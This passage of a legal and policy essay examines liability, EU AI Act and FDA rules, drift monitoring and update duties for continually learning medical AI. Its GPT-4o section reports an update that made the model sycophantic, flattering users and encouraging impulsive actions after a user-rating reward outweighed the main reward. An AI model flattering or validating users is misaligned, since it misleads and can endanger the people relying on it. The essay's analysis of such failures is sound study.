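Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider fixed them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation (European Commission, *Article 43*). The provider cannot know the future value of every weight, so the most workable reading is that it must fix the range within which the system may change. If the company's documents allowed each copy to retrain as long as it caught at least 93% of urgent messages, a copy that caught 94% would be within the plan, while the troubled clinic's copy, at 85%,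 would be outside it. A promise that the system "will improve with use" should not be enough, because an assessor could not test it.

The Act requires less outside scrutiny than the FDA's process in some cases. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so a system may be released without anyone outside the company having read the plan. Separate EU rules often require an independent assessor for medical devices.

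Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from. The message system has such a loop because staff can correct only the flags they see. Once a clinic's copy stops flagging one kind of message, the monthly corrections contain nothing that would teach the copy to start again. The company could break this loop by asking staff to judge a random sample of unflagged messages.

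The amendment that postponed these high-risk rules took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. If the message system counts as a medical device, the rules will probably not apply to it until 2 August 2028, the date Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives for AI in regulated products. Even then, the Commission may limit how far the Act applies where a sector's rules already contain similar requirements (SCL, *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*).

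The EU's new product liability directive also uses the term "substantial modification", but for deciding who must pay compensation.

### Would safety rules keep learning out of risky products?

In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (2022), Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre predicted that such rules would rarely permit continual learning where people could get hurt. They reasoned that regulators certify a specific version of a system, and that learning may change its behaviour afterwards. Two identical products could become different because they were used in different places. Experts drafting international vehicle rules had reached a preliminary consensus against allowing continual learning. The researchers read the proposed Article 43(4) as permitting learning only if the provider could foresee how performance would change, which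 they thought might be "virtually impossible" in some settings.

The prediction was too broad. The FDA includes automatic updates among the changes it will consider, and EU legislators kept the exception for changes fixed in advance. Both accept that a regulator can approve limits on a system's behaviour without knowing its exact future state. But the prediction still looks right for unrestricted learning. Few plans have been authorised, which suggests that even bounded learning remains unusual in medicine.

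Fernández Llorca and colleagues also concluded that debates about liability should focus on other features of AI, such as its unpredictability, because regulators would keep continual learning out of dangerous products. They were right that a frozen system can also be unpredictable, but their conclusion depends on a regulator checking the product before sale. Where no such check is required, a company can let its software learn freely after sale, and a court may be the first public body to examine the result.

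### A change plan for the message system

The company could have adopted the following plan in January without waiting for any regulator to require it.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted data | Retraining may use a cleared flag only if a clinician has read the message and recorded that it was not urgent. Each month, a clinician also judges a random sample of unmarked messages, and retraining uses those judgements. |
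| Minimum performance | Each clinic's new copy must mark at least 93% of the 400 urgent messages in a fixed test set. The company never trains on these messages. It also limits how many ordinary messages a copy may mark as urgent. |
| Failure | If a copy scores below 93%, the clinic's system automatically returns to its previous version, and the company investigates. |
| Doses | Every version, including the first, declines questions about doses. The company tests this before each release, and a single answer counts as a failure. |
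| Changes to the plan | A named manager must approve them in writing and give reasons. |

The January version marks 380 of the 400 test messages, and a new copy passes if it marks at least 372. If the test set reflects the clinic's messages, the June copy would have marked only 340 and failed, and the clinic would have gone back to the May version. If that version still performed as well as the January one, the plan would have prevented all 16 extra misses from June to September. The data rule might have prevented the decline altogether, because tidying the screen would no longer have counted as a correction.

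The rule on doses would probably have prevented the other injury. A rule that applied only to retrained versions would not have been enough, since the January version could already answer such questions.

The 93% floor is below the January score of 95% because scores vary by chance. A retrained copy that is just as good as the January version but misses different messages would score below 95% more than 40% of the time, but below 93% only about 3% of the time. However, if every copy fell to 93%, the 50 clinics together would miss 140 urgent messages a month instead of 100. The company would have to justify those 40 extra misses by showing what patients gained from the retraining.

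The result also depends on what is in the test set. Suppose the June copy no longer marks one in ten of the clinic's urgent messages. If messages of that kind make up 40 of the 400 test messages, the copy's score falls to 85%. If they make up only four, the score falls to 94% and the copy passes. The company should therefore include enough of each important kind of message, including rare kinds, and set a separate minimum score for the most dangerous kinds.

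A fixed test set is least useful when the messages change. Suppose a clinic introduces an online form in July, and half of its 40 urgent messages then arrive as short answers in boxes. The copy still catches 19 of the 20 ordinary messages, but only 15 of the 20 sent through the form. That is 34 of 40, or 85%, the same rate as the troubled clinic's copy. Its score on the fixed test is still 95%, because every message in the test set dates from before the form.

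The plan could also stop the clinic from fixing the problem. Suppose retraining on the new messages produces a copy that catches 19 of 20 urgent messages sent through the form but only 92% of the older kind. This copy would catch about 37 of the clinic's 40 urgent messages, but it would fail the fixed test, and the clinic would return to the version that catches 34.

The company should therefore keep the old test set and add a second one, made up of recent messages that clinicians have judged. If a version does well on one and badly on the other, a person should decide whether to release it. Somebody also needs to notice repeated failures, because a clinic whose new copies keep failing will stay on the same version for months without anyone having chosen that.

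Writing a plan also creates evidence. In *Litigation readiness strategies for evolving AI product liability rules*, Hogan Lovells expects courts to look for proof that a manufacturer managed its system throughout its life, including version control and records of changes. A company that followed a sensible plan would have a good answer to a claim of carelessness, though not a complete one, because the plan itself might have been careless. If a company wrote down a floor of 93% and then released a copy at 85%, it would be worse off than if it had written nothing, since the plan would show that it knew what to check.

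### Plans for foundation models

The message system's plan works because the system has only one use. A foundation model has too many uses to list, which conflicts with the FDA's requirement that changes be specific and leave the intended use unchanged.

One solution is to base the plan on the finished product. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, which is neither guidance nor policy, on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images in response to open-ended requests. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the device maker would have to evaluate the finished device, not just the foundation model. For the message system, this would mean testing how well it marks messages and whether it declines dose questions, but not the model's unrelated abilities.

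This does not help if the supplier changes the model without telling the device maker. The FDA asked how makers should detect such updates and suggested contracts and technical controls. The consultancy Innolitics, which helps companies apply to the FDA, advises them to negotiate a fixed version of the model and advance notice of changes (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026)). It also proposes repeating a test every night to catch unannounced changes. The message company could do this by running its 400 urgent messages through all 50 copies each night, for a total of 20,000 readings.

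The FDA also suggested a voluntary file in which a model's developer could give it confidential information, such as the source of the training data and a commitment to announce updates. Device makers could refer to this file in their applications. But the FDA recognises that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and a small company may have little power to make them do so.

There is little experience to draw on. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. Innolitics says that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product that includes a language model, but that a fixed protocol made the product's decisions. The two accounts may differ only in how they classify the product.

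A plan for the foundation model itself is harder to write. The FDA's paper suggests evaluating generative AI devices somewhat as doctors are evaluated, by testing a range of abilities and then observing performance in more realistic settings. Examiners can test a doctor on a sample of cases because human skills tend to go together. Retraining a model, however, may improve one skill and damage another that seems closely related, so a developer that retests only a sample of abilities could easily miss the damage.

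Even a good test result for one use leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a developer asks its model 1,000 representative dose questions and finds no errors. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.3%. The general assistant in the earlier example answers 50,000 dose questions a month, so as many as 150 of those answers could be wrong. The developer would need similar evidence for every other dangerous use, and would need to gather it again after each significant update.

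A foundation model developer can still commit to limiting the data it trains on, keeping every released version, and refusing to release a version that gives more help with a listed danger than the previous one. It can also commit to keeping logs of what the model learned after release, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes. The Initiative also suggests separating the parts of a model that learn from the parts that keep it safe, but acknowledges that none of its proposals is fully developed. These commitments would reduce known dangers and make later investigation easier, but they would not show that the model was safe for a use nobody had considered.

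The FDA has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)). Some exchange of this kind may be unavoidable for products with open-ended uses. Patients bear the risk until somebody notices a problem, and at the troubled clinic each month of delay meant four more missed messages. The exchange is therefore fair to patients only if monitoring finds problems quickly.

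## Monitoring for changes in behaviour

How quickly a developer can find a problem after release depends largely on how soon anyone learns the right answers. A weather forecaster knows by the next evening whether it rained. The message company may never learn that an unmarked message was urgent, because staff have no particular reason to open it.

### What a developer can watch

| What to watch | In the message system | When the company could see it | What it can miss |
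|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The length, format and wording of messages | At once | Whether the change matters |
| Outputs | How many messages of each kind a copy marks | At once | Whether the marks are right |
| Corrections | Which flags each clinic's staff clear | At once | Urgent messages without a flag |
| Outcomes | Urgent messages that staff later find unmarked | Days or months later, or never | Cases nobody followed up |
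| Complaints | Reports from clinics and patients | Usually after harm or a near miss | Faults nobody noticed |
| New uses | Dose questions in the text box | At once | Uses that leave no record |

*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, monitored the inputs of a model that predicts which chronically ill patients will need hospital care. In mid-2023 its software detected a shift in the results of one blood test, after laboratories had started using a new test kit that spring. The warning was correct, but the model did not rely on that test heavily enough for the shift to affect patients' scores. Input monitoring can therefore quickly detect a real change that turns out to be harmless.

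Outputs are also easy to count, but the total may not reveal a change. From June the troubled clinic's copy marks 34 messages a month as urgent, down from 38. In a real clinic the number of urgent messages would vary by about six either way from month to month, so nobody would notice a drop of four. Counting each kind of message separately works better. If a copy usually marks four messages of one kind each month, a month with none would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

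The corrections might have revealed the problem even earlier. If one clinic's staff clear every flag of a kind that the other 49 clinics mostly keep, the company can see this before the retraining does any damage. It already has the data, because the retraining uses it. A weekly search of the text box for drug names would have found the dose questions in June. Instead, an engineer came across them by accident on 1 September. Software can run both checks without anyone at the company reading a patient's message.

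### Drift in clinical systems

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release. Nobody altered the models during that time. Kopanitsa measured how often each system gave a higher risk score to a patient who went on to have the predicted problem than to one who didn't. Guessing would give a result of 0.50. After the first six months, the four systems' results had fallen from 0.82 to 0.78, from 0.80 to 0.75, from 0.84 to 0.82 and from 0.86 to 0.79.

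The systems' estimates of risk became unreliable sooner than their ranking of patients. In the first six months, the ranking score of the two busiest systems dropped by only 0.01, but their predicted percentages no longer matched patients' outcomes. This matters where staff act on a threshold, such as a 20% risk. Missing and late data, such as blood results that had not arrived when the model ran, tended to increase before or alongside the decline. This does not prove that missing data caused the decline. The study also excluded systems that developers were retraining, so the message system could behave quite differently.

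*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading a falling score can be. It examines a tool that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find patients likely to be hospitalised or die within 90 days. The study used the records of 7.2 million veterans from 2016 to 2021. Among the patients the tool placed in the riskiest tenth, the share who were hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant 18,288 more false alarms. The study found no significant drift before the pandemic.

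The tool caught about 48% of the real cases at both the start and the end, but those cases became rarer, falling from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%, while the tool still flagged a tenth of everyone. Even if it had caught exactly the same share of cases as before, that change alone would have reduced the proportion of flagged veterans who were real cases from 18.3% to about 14.4%. The extra false alarms could waste nurses' time, but they are poor evidence that the tool had become worse at distinguishing real cases from other patients. Kolla and colleagues also recalculated the scores afterwards, and the tool only went into use in 2019.

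Courts should be wary of general statistics about drift. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) repeats a common claim that over 90% of AI models can get worse with time. The figure seems to come from a study of 128 combinations of models and datasets, 91% of which got worse. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that this is not an estimate of how many medical tools will get worse once in use.

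### Outcomes that arrive late or never

In Kopanitsa's study, the organisation knew within one to three days whether a patient had moved to intensive care, but a confirmed diagnosis at a specialist clinic took two to eight weeks. Some predicted outcomes never happen because people act on the system's warning. If a warning leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient stays well, the warning may look like a false alarm in the record.

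Misses are worse, because often nobody looks for them. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers what would happen if British hospitals let AI report normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals usually find errors by comparing different radiologists' readings, and they would lose this check. The article suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI classifies as normal, because people report few of the faults they encounter in medical devices. A clinic loses its check in the same way when its staff stop opening unmarked messages.

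Deciding which patient messages are hazards takes a lot of work. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, had three physicians judge each of 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. The physicians identified 165 messages (8.2%) as hazards, though they did not always agree at first. None of the tools tested could catch 80% of the hazards while leaving 80% of the harmless messages unflagged. One arrangement caught 94%, but only by sending 878 of every 1,000 messages to a clinician, so the invented company's 95% is generous.

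A single random sample with no missed urgent messages is weak evidence that a clinic's copy has not drifted. Suppose a clinic receives about 490 messages, of which 40, or 8.2%, are urgent. The copy leaves 450 unmarked, and a clinician reads 100 of those, chosen at random. If the copy has missed six urgent messages, the clinician has a 22% chance of finding none of them. If it has missed two, the chance is 60%.

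A language model could do the reading more cheaply. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* proposes this for checking a tool used in radiology. But GPT-5.5, since superseded, caught only 32% of the hazards in the Medicaid messages when given the message alone. A checker needs information that the system it is checking lacked, such as what happened to the patient next.

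### An alarm for the message system

Suppose instead that staff at every clinic read all messages by the end of the day and record any urgent ones the system missed. The company can then use a method from factory quality control. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes this method as setting limits for normal variation and treating a result outside them as a signal.

The January version misses each urgent message with a probability of 5%. If the misses are independent, the probability of five or more in a month with 40 urgent messages is one minus the probabilities of zero, one, two, three and four:

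1 − (0.1285 + 0.2706 + 0.2777 + 0.1851 + 0.0901) ≈ 0.048

A threshold of five misses would therefore trigger a false alarm in about 4.8% of months at any one clinic, or about 2.4 times a month across 50 clinics. If a copy's accuracy falls to 85%, the same calculation gives a 74% chance of an alarm in the first month and about a 93% chance (1 − 0.26²) within two months.

| Alarm sounds at | False alarms a month, 50 clinics | Catches a fall to 85% in one month | Within two months |
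|---|---|---|---|
| 4 misses | 6.9 | 87% | 98% |
| 5 misses | 2.4 | 74% | 93% |
| 6 misses | 0.7 | 57% | 81% |

No alarm setting detects drift quickly without also producing false alarms. With the alarm set at five and one clinic drifting each year, the company would investigate about 29 false alarms for every real one. After investigating 20 false alarms, staff may check the next alarm less carefully.

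The company could avoid false alarms almost entirely by monitoring only the average over all clinics, but it would then miss the fault. With 49 clinics at 95% and one at 85%, the average is 94.8%. The 50 clinics together would miss 104 urgent messages instead of 100. That total normally varies by about ten either way, so a company could check the average carefully every month and honestly report that nothing had changed.

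### When the company should have known

At the troubled clinic, the alarm would have sounded at the end of June, after six misses. Those misses could have been bad luck, but they were enough to justify a closer look. If someone had examined the clinic's corrections in early July, they would have found staff clearing every flag of one kind. It is therefore fair to say that the company should have known about the problem some time in July, before the complaint on 1 August and well before the injury in October.

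This date depends on what monitoring a reasonable company would have done. It moves back to the spring if such a company would have compared clearing rates between clinics, but there may be no such date before the complaint if it would have watched only the average. A patient harmed in June could not rely on the monthly count, because even a perfect count would have come too late. That patient would have to argue that the company should have tested the copy before releasing it or looked at the corrections.

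If a reasonable company would have searched the text box, the date for the dose questions moves from 1 September to June. The patient who received a wrong answer in July would then have a much better claim.

### The Hand formula

A court needs some way to decide how much monitoring was reasonable. The best-known answer comes from *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man who should have been looking after it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is careless if:

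B < P × L

When a precaution only reduces a risk, the right comparison is between its cost and the expected harm it prevents. Suppose the monthly checks cost the message company $120,000 a year, or $200 per clinic per month. Without them, one clinic a year drifts for six months, with four extra misses a month. One miss in 20 causes an injury, and each injury costs $500,000. The expected harm is:

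6 × 4 × 1/20 × $500,000 = $600,000

With the checks, the alarm takes 1.36 months on average to sound (1 ÷ 0.737). If the company stops the drift as soon as it does, the expected harm is:

1.36 × 4 × 1/20 × $500,000 ≈ $136,000

The checks therefore prevent about $464,000 of harm and cost $120,000, so a company that omits them is careless by this test. If each injury cost $100,000, the checks would prevent only about $93,000 of harm, and omitting them would not be careless. The harm prevented equals the cost of the checks when each injury costs about $129,000.

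The calculation assumes that staff already read every message. If they don't, someone has to read the 450 unmarked ones. At one minute each and $60 an hour, this would add $270,000 a year across the 50 clinics. The total would then be $390,000, still $74,000 below $464,000.

A cheaper precaution can also make an expensive one unnecessary. Suppose comparing clearing rates costs $10,000 a year and prevents three quarters of the harm. The monthly count can then reduce only the remaining quarter, so it prevents about $116,000 of harm, slightly less than it costs. A claimant would have a stronger case against the company for omitting the cheap check than for omitting the expensive one.

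### What the formula leaves out

The result depends on numbers that nobody knows well. If one miss in 100 causes an injury, rather than one in 20, the checks again cost more than they save. Few companies have measured this rate, and an expert for either side could choose a plausible figure that supports their case. The formula is more useful for showing which facts matter than for settling a close case.

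Weighing the cost of checks against the cost of injuries treats a dollar the same way whoever loses it, even though the company saves the cost of skipped checks and patients suffer the injuries. Because compensation partly reflects lost earnings, a strict calculation would also justify checking a clinic's copy of the system less often if the clinic's patients are poor or retired, which few people would accept.

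English judges consider the cost of precautions but sometimes give it little weight. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing outside the ground. She lost because such an injury was so unlikely, but Lord Reid added that if cricket created a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". A judge who took that view might require the monthly checks even at $100,000 an injury, since without them the company could expect to injure more than one patient a year. American juries seldom calculate whether a precaution is worth its cost either. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, contains no formula, and jurors consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

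A company may also be unable to pay for the harm it risks. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with assets of $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. Spending an extra $150 million on safety would cut the chance of this from 0.5% to 0.1%. The precaution easily passes Hand's test, because it prevents $800 million of expected harm. But the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by just $20 million. Negligence law gives it another reason to spend the money, because a developer that has taken enough care may not be liable at all.

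The formula's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on what other companies do, since they currently do little monitoring. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes the monitoring of radiology AI as often manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback and occasional audits. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group that has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into practice, has only recently given monitoring more attention. A company that does no monitoring could truthfully say that many others do the same, but the formula would still count against it.

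### The monitoring duty in the EU AI Act

Hogan Lovells notes that courts and regulators differ on whether manufacturers of adaptive medical AI have a continuing duty to monitor their products. The EU AI Act imposes such a duty on providers of high-risk systems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* page, a provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. A provider that already has such a plan under the EU's medical device rules may add the new duties to that plan.

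A company that waited for complaints would not be monitoring "actively", as the article requires. But the article sets no alarm threshold and requires only that the monitoring be proportionate to the technology and its risks. It also doesn't specify whether an average over all customers is enough. An average shouldn't be enough for the message system, because each clinic has a different copy and the average doesn't show how any one copy behaves. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, which may settle these questions.

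The monitoring duty in Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendments delayed only the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. But Chapter III contains both the rules that decide which systems are high-risk and the requirements that the provider has to monitor. A provider can hardly check compliance with requirements that do not yet apply, so the duty will probably have little effect until they do.

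For the message system, the date could be earlier than the August 2028 date for medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's list of sensitive uses includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". If marking urgent messages counts as emergency triage, the date is 2 December 2027.

Monitoring under Article 72 also depends on cooperation from deployers. The article allows for data from them, but the message company cannot count misses that a clinic never records. A sensible contract would specify who reads the unmarked messages and require the clinics to record any misses.

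### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan's most serious criticism of liability is that it discourages developers from investigating the risks of their products. A company that tests its system thoroughly creates records that may show the system caused an injury and the company knew of the danger. That knowledge can expose the company to punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. Makers of drugs and cars have the same incentive not to test, but regulators require them to. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for the most advanced AI, because no comparable regulator exists and the developers have most of the expertise needed to find the risks.

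The message company's accounts show how this could work. Suppose it does no checks, and only one injured patient in four discovers the missed message and wins compensation. The company expects to pay $150,000 a year, a quarter of the $600,000 of harm. The checks would cost $120,000 and reduce the harm to $136,000. If courts accept the checks as reasonable care, the company pays no compensation and saves $30,000. But if every remaining victim can use the company's own records to win, its total cost is $256,000, which is $106,000 more than if it had done no checks.

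The usual reply is that liability also depends on what a company should have known. In *Lance v Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug when it has "actual or constructive knowledge" that nobody should take it. Constructive knowledge is what the company would have learned by taking reasonable care. A company can therefore still be liable if it deletes its logs, and it can present any investigation it carries out as evidence of care.

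This reply is legally correct, but it only partly removes the incentive. To show what the company should have known in July, the patient has to show what a check would have found. That is easy if the company kept the June copy and the clinic's corrections, and very hard if it kept neither. If a company failed to keep records that a careful company would have kept, courts could help by assuming that those records would have supported the patient. Courts also need to give companies credit for checking. If a judge treats every false alarm in the log as a warning that the company ignored, the 29 investigations that found nothing will count against it.

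Ramakrishnan thinks that replacing negligence with strict liability would not solve the problem. A company that has to pay for every injury it is shown to have caused has even more reason to avoid creating evidence of causation, and it cannot defend itself by showing that it took care. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages where a developer loses a case and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators. This would make ignorance more expensive only when somebody sues, and three of the four injured patients in the example never do, because they never learn that the system missed their message.

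Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require developers to investigate before anyone is hurt, and must let independent people check that they have. Article 72 meets the first requirement for high-risk systems, since providers must monitor them whether or not a patient complains.

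## Deciding when to update, warn or withdraw

Monitoring protects patients only if somebody acts on the results. Once the message company knows, or should know, that a clinic's copy has got worse, it can restore an earlier version, warn the clinic, limit what the system does, or switch it off. Delay leaves patients at risk, but a hurried repair can injure people too. If the system is hosted (run on the developer's own computers), a bad repair can reach every customer at once.

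### Warning and recall after sale

American courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It binds nobody until a court adopts it. Under section 10, a seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. A reasonable seller would do so when four conditions hold:

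1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people who need the warning and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk.
3. The seller can get the warning to those people, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Older cases show why the second and third conditions are there. In *Comstock v General Motors* (1959), the company learned soon after selling its 1953 Buicks that their brakes could fail. It told dealers to repair them but did not tell the owners, and a mechanic was badly hurt when a Buick with failed brakes hit him. Michigan's highest court held that the company should have warned owners promptly. The message company could warn its customers more easily than a carmaker can trace the owners of used cars, because it has a list of 50 clinics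 and can put a notice on their screens within minutes. Any dispute would mostly be about the first condition, specifically when the company should have known of the problem.

The company has no contact with patients, so it would normally warn the clinic. In *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), Canada's highest court accepted that the maker of a breast implant could meet its continuing duty to warn by informing surgeons. The maker lost because it had received dozens of reports of unexplained ruptures and had not told the surgeons about them.

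Section 11 is much more favorable to sellers. It makes them liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order specifically requires the recall or they undertake one voluntarily, and in either case they carry it out carelessly. The Institute reasoned that products get safer as makers redesign them, and that improving a product would become ruinously expensive if every improvement obliged the maker to recall the older models.

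That reasoning is weak for a hosted system, because the company can restore an old version without collecting anything. A court might still apply section 11 as written. But the patient whose message went unmarked may not need a duty to recall, because the patient can argue that the company was careless to put the June copy into service. Section 11 is a bigger obstacle when the model is frozen and only its surroundings have changed. The patient would then have to argue that a company that runs a system every day is responsible for continuing to run it, unlike a seller that parted with its product years ago.

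Some states also have a narrower duty to warn. In *Gregory v Cincinnati Incorporated* (1995), Michigan's highest court refused to recognise a duty to recall or repair, and limited the duty to warn to defects that existed when the product was made. Section 10 has no such limit. In Michigan, much could depend on whether a court treats the June copy as a new product or as the January copy after some use.

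A court may also decide that neither section applies. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) questions whether AI is a "product" at all when teams continually manage and service it. If it is a service, ordinary negligence law governs how the company runs it, which might suit the patient better. A developer that instead publishes its weights for anyone to download is in a worse position than a car maker, because it may not know who has copies and cannot change them.

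### When updating creates a duty

English courts may reach a similar result by considering what responsibility the developer has taken on. According to A&O Shearman, the UK taskforce thinks an application developer is more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has already released updates to address risks of harm. The message company's monthly retraining would be weaker evidence of such a duty if its only aim was to suit each clinic's preferences.

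The taskforce relies on *Tulip Trading v van der Laan*, a 2023 Court of Appeal decision. Tulip, a company owned by the computer scientist Craig Wright, said hackers had taken the keys to its Bitcoin, then worth about $4 billion. It wanted the court to make Bitcoin's developers change the software so that it could recover the money. Clifford Chance's *Code is Law* (2023) explains why the court thought the claim arguable. The court assumed that only the developers could change the software. The developers also fixed bugs that other people reported, which suggested that they were making decisions on behalf of Bitcoin owners. If they owed the owners a duty not to weaken the software's security, they might also owe a duty to fix bugs drawn to their attention.

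This is weak authority for a negligence claim. The court held only that Tulip had a realistic argument for a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty of loyalty, and did not consider the negligence claim. Lord Justice Birss acknowledged that Tulip could win only through "a significant development of the common law", as quoted in Rosling King's *Tulip Trading Ltd v Van Der Laan & Others* (2023). No trial tested the argument, because Tulip dropped the case in April 2024 (Law360's *Craig Wright’s Tulip Trading discontinues High Court of England and Wales claim* (2024)).

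The taskforce's view also seems to discourage diligence. If sending a safety update makes a duty more likely, a cautious lawyer might advise a developer not to send one. This worry has some basis, since Clifford Chance report that some of the Bitcoin developers publicly distanced themselves from further work, some citing the legal risk. A&O Shearman reply that withholding an update is probably riskier. A court may find a duty anyway, and then the missing update could be the breach, and more people will have been hurt.

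A rough calculation supports the reply in most cases. Suppose a known fault will injure ten patients if the company leaves it alone and two if it sends out a repair, and each injury costs $500,000. Suppose also that sending the repair raises the chance of a court finding a duty to 80%, and that the company loses whenever there is a duty. With the repair, it expects to pay:

0.8 × 2 × $500,000 = $800,000

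If *p* is the chance that the company has a duty even if it doesn't make the repair, leaving the fault alone has an expected cost of *p* × $5 million, which exceeds $800,000 when *p* is above 16%. A company that sells software for sorting patients' messages should assume that *p* is much higher. A volunteer who maintains free software might reasonably assume it is lower, so the objection is strongest for people like the Bitcoin developers.

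The reasoning in *Tulip* also relied heavily on control, and the message company controls its system whether or not it sends updates. A court that gave more weight to control than to past repairs would give developers less reason to do nothing.

Hurwitz and Lu (2026) report in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that, in American courts, a company's promise to follow good practice does not usually create a duty by itself. The claimant typically has to show that somebody relied on the promise or that the company's conduct increased the risk. If the message company told clinics that it checked every copy monthly, and a clinic stopped its own checks as a result, the clinic's patients could point to that reliance.

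### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update can also cause harm. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. By the company's own account, the update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes intended to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

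Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.6 on the main reward and 0.3 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a share *w* of the total reward, the honest answer's total is 0.6 − 0.3*w* and the flattering answer's is 0.4 + 0.5*w*. Training therefore favours the flattering answer once *w* exceeds 25%. This can happen without anyone wanting flattery, just as nobody at the message company wanted its system to ignore urgent messages.

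The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for it. The company chose to rely on its measurements over its testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

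OpenAI's update had reached all users by Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI admitted it had not announced the update because it had expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even when the measurements look good.

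A claimant injured during those few days would have useful evidence, since OpenAI knew of the risk, did not test for it and overruled people who had noticed something. But an admitted mistake isn't necessarily negligence. The testers' concerns were vague, and some were about tone and style. A company that blocked every update someone found slightly off might also hold back improvements that protect people. OpenAI's response is harder to criticise than its decision to release, because it first changed the instructions, which was quick, and then replaced the model, which was more thorough.

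The episode also shows that a warning may not be enough. OpenAI could have told every user that ChatGPT had become too agreeable, but a person whose bad idea the model has just praised would find it hard to discount the praise. The third condition in section 10 requires that people can act on a warning as well as receive it, and where they can't, the developer has to change the system.

### Raine v. OpenAI

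Matthew and Maria Raine allege that OpenAI deliberately weakened its safeguards. Their son Adam killed himself on 11 April 2025, aged 16, and they sued the company in San Francisco that August. OpenAI released the sycophantic update about two weeks after his death, so it cannot have contributed. Their claim concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o and the rules OpenAI wrote for those versions.

According to the amended complaint of October 2025, OpenAI's rules originally required its models to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, days before it released GPT-4o, the company allegedly replaced this with an instruction not to change the subject or end the conversation. In February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content and instead told the model to take care in risky situations. The parents say Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in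 January to 300 a day in April, and the share containing self-harm content rose from 1.6% to 17%.

Only the February change came after GPT-4o's release. If the parents prove it, they will have a dated decision by identifiable people, which is much easier to judge than behavior the model learned in training. They would still have to show when the new rule began to affect the version Adam was using. The rule may not have caused the increase in his use, since a person in growing distress might have written more anyway. OpenAI can also argue that refusing to talk may leave a suicidal person with nobody to turn to.

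OpenAI denies responsibility for the death and says ChatGPT directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. No court has decided which account is right.

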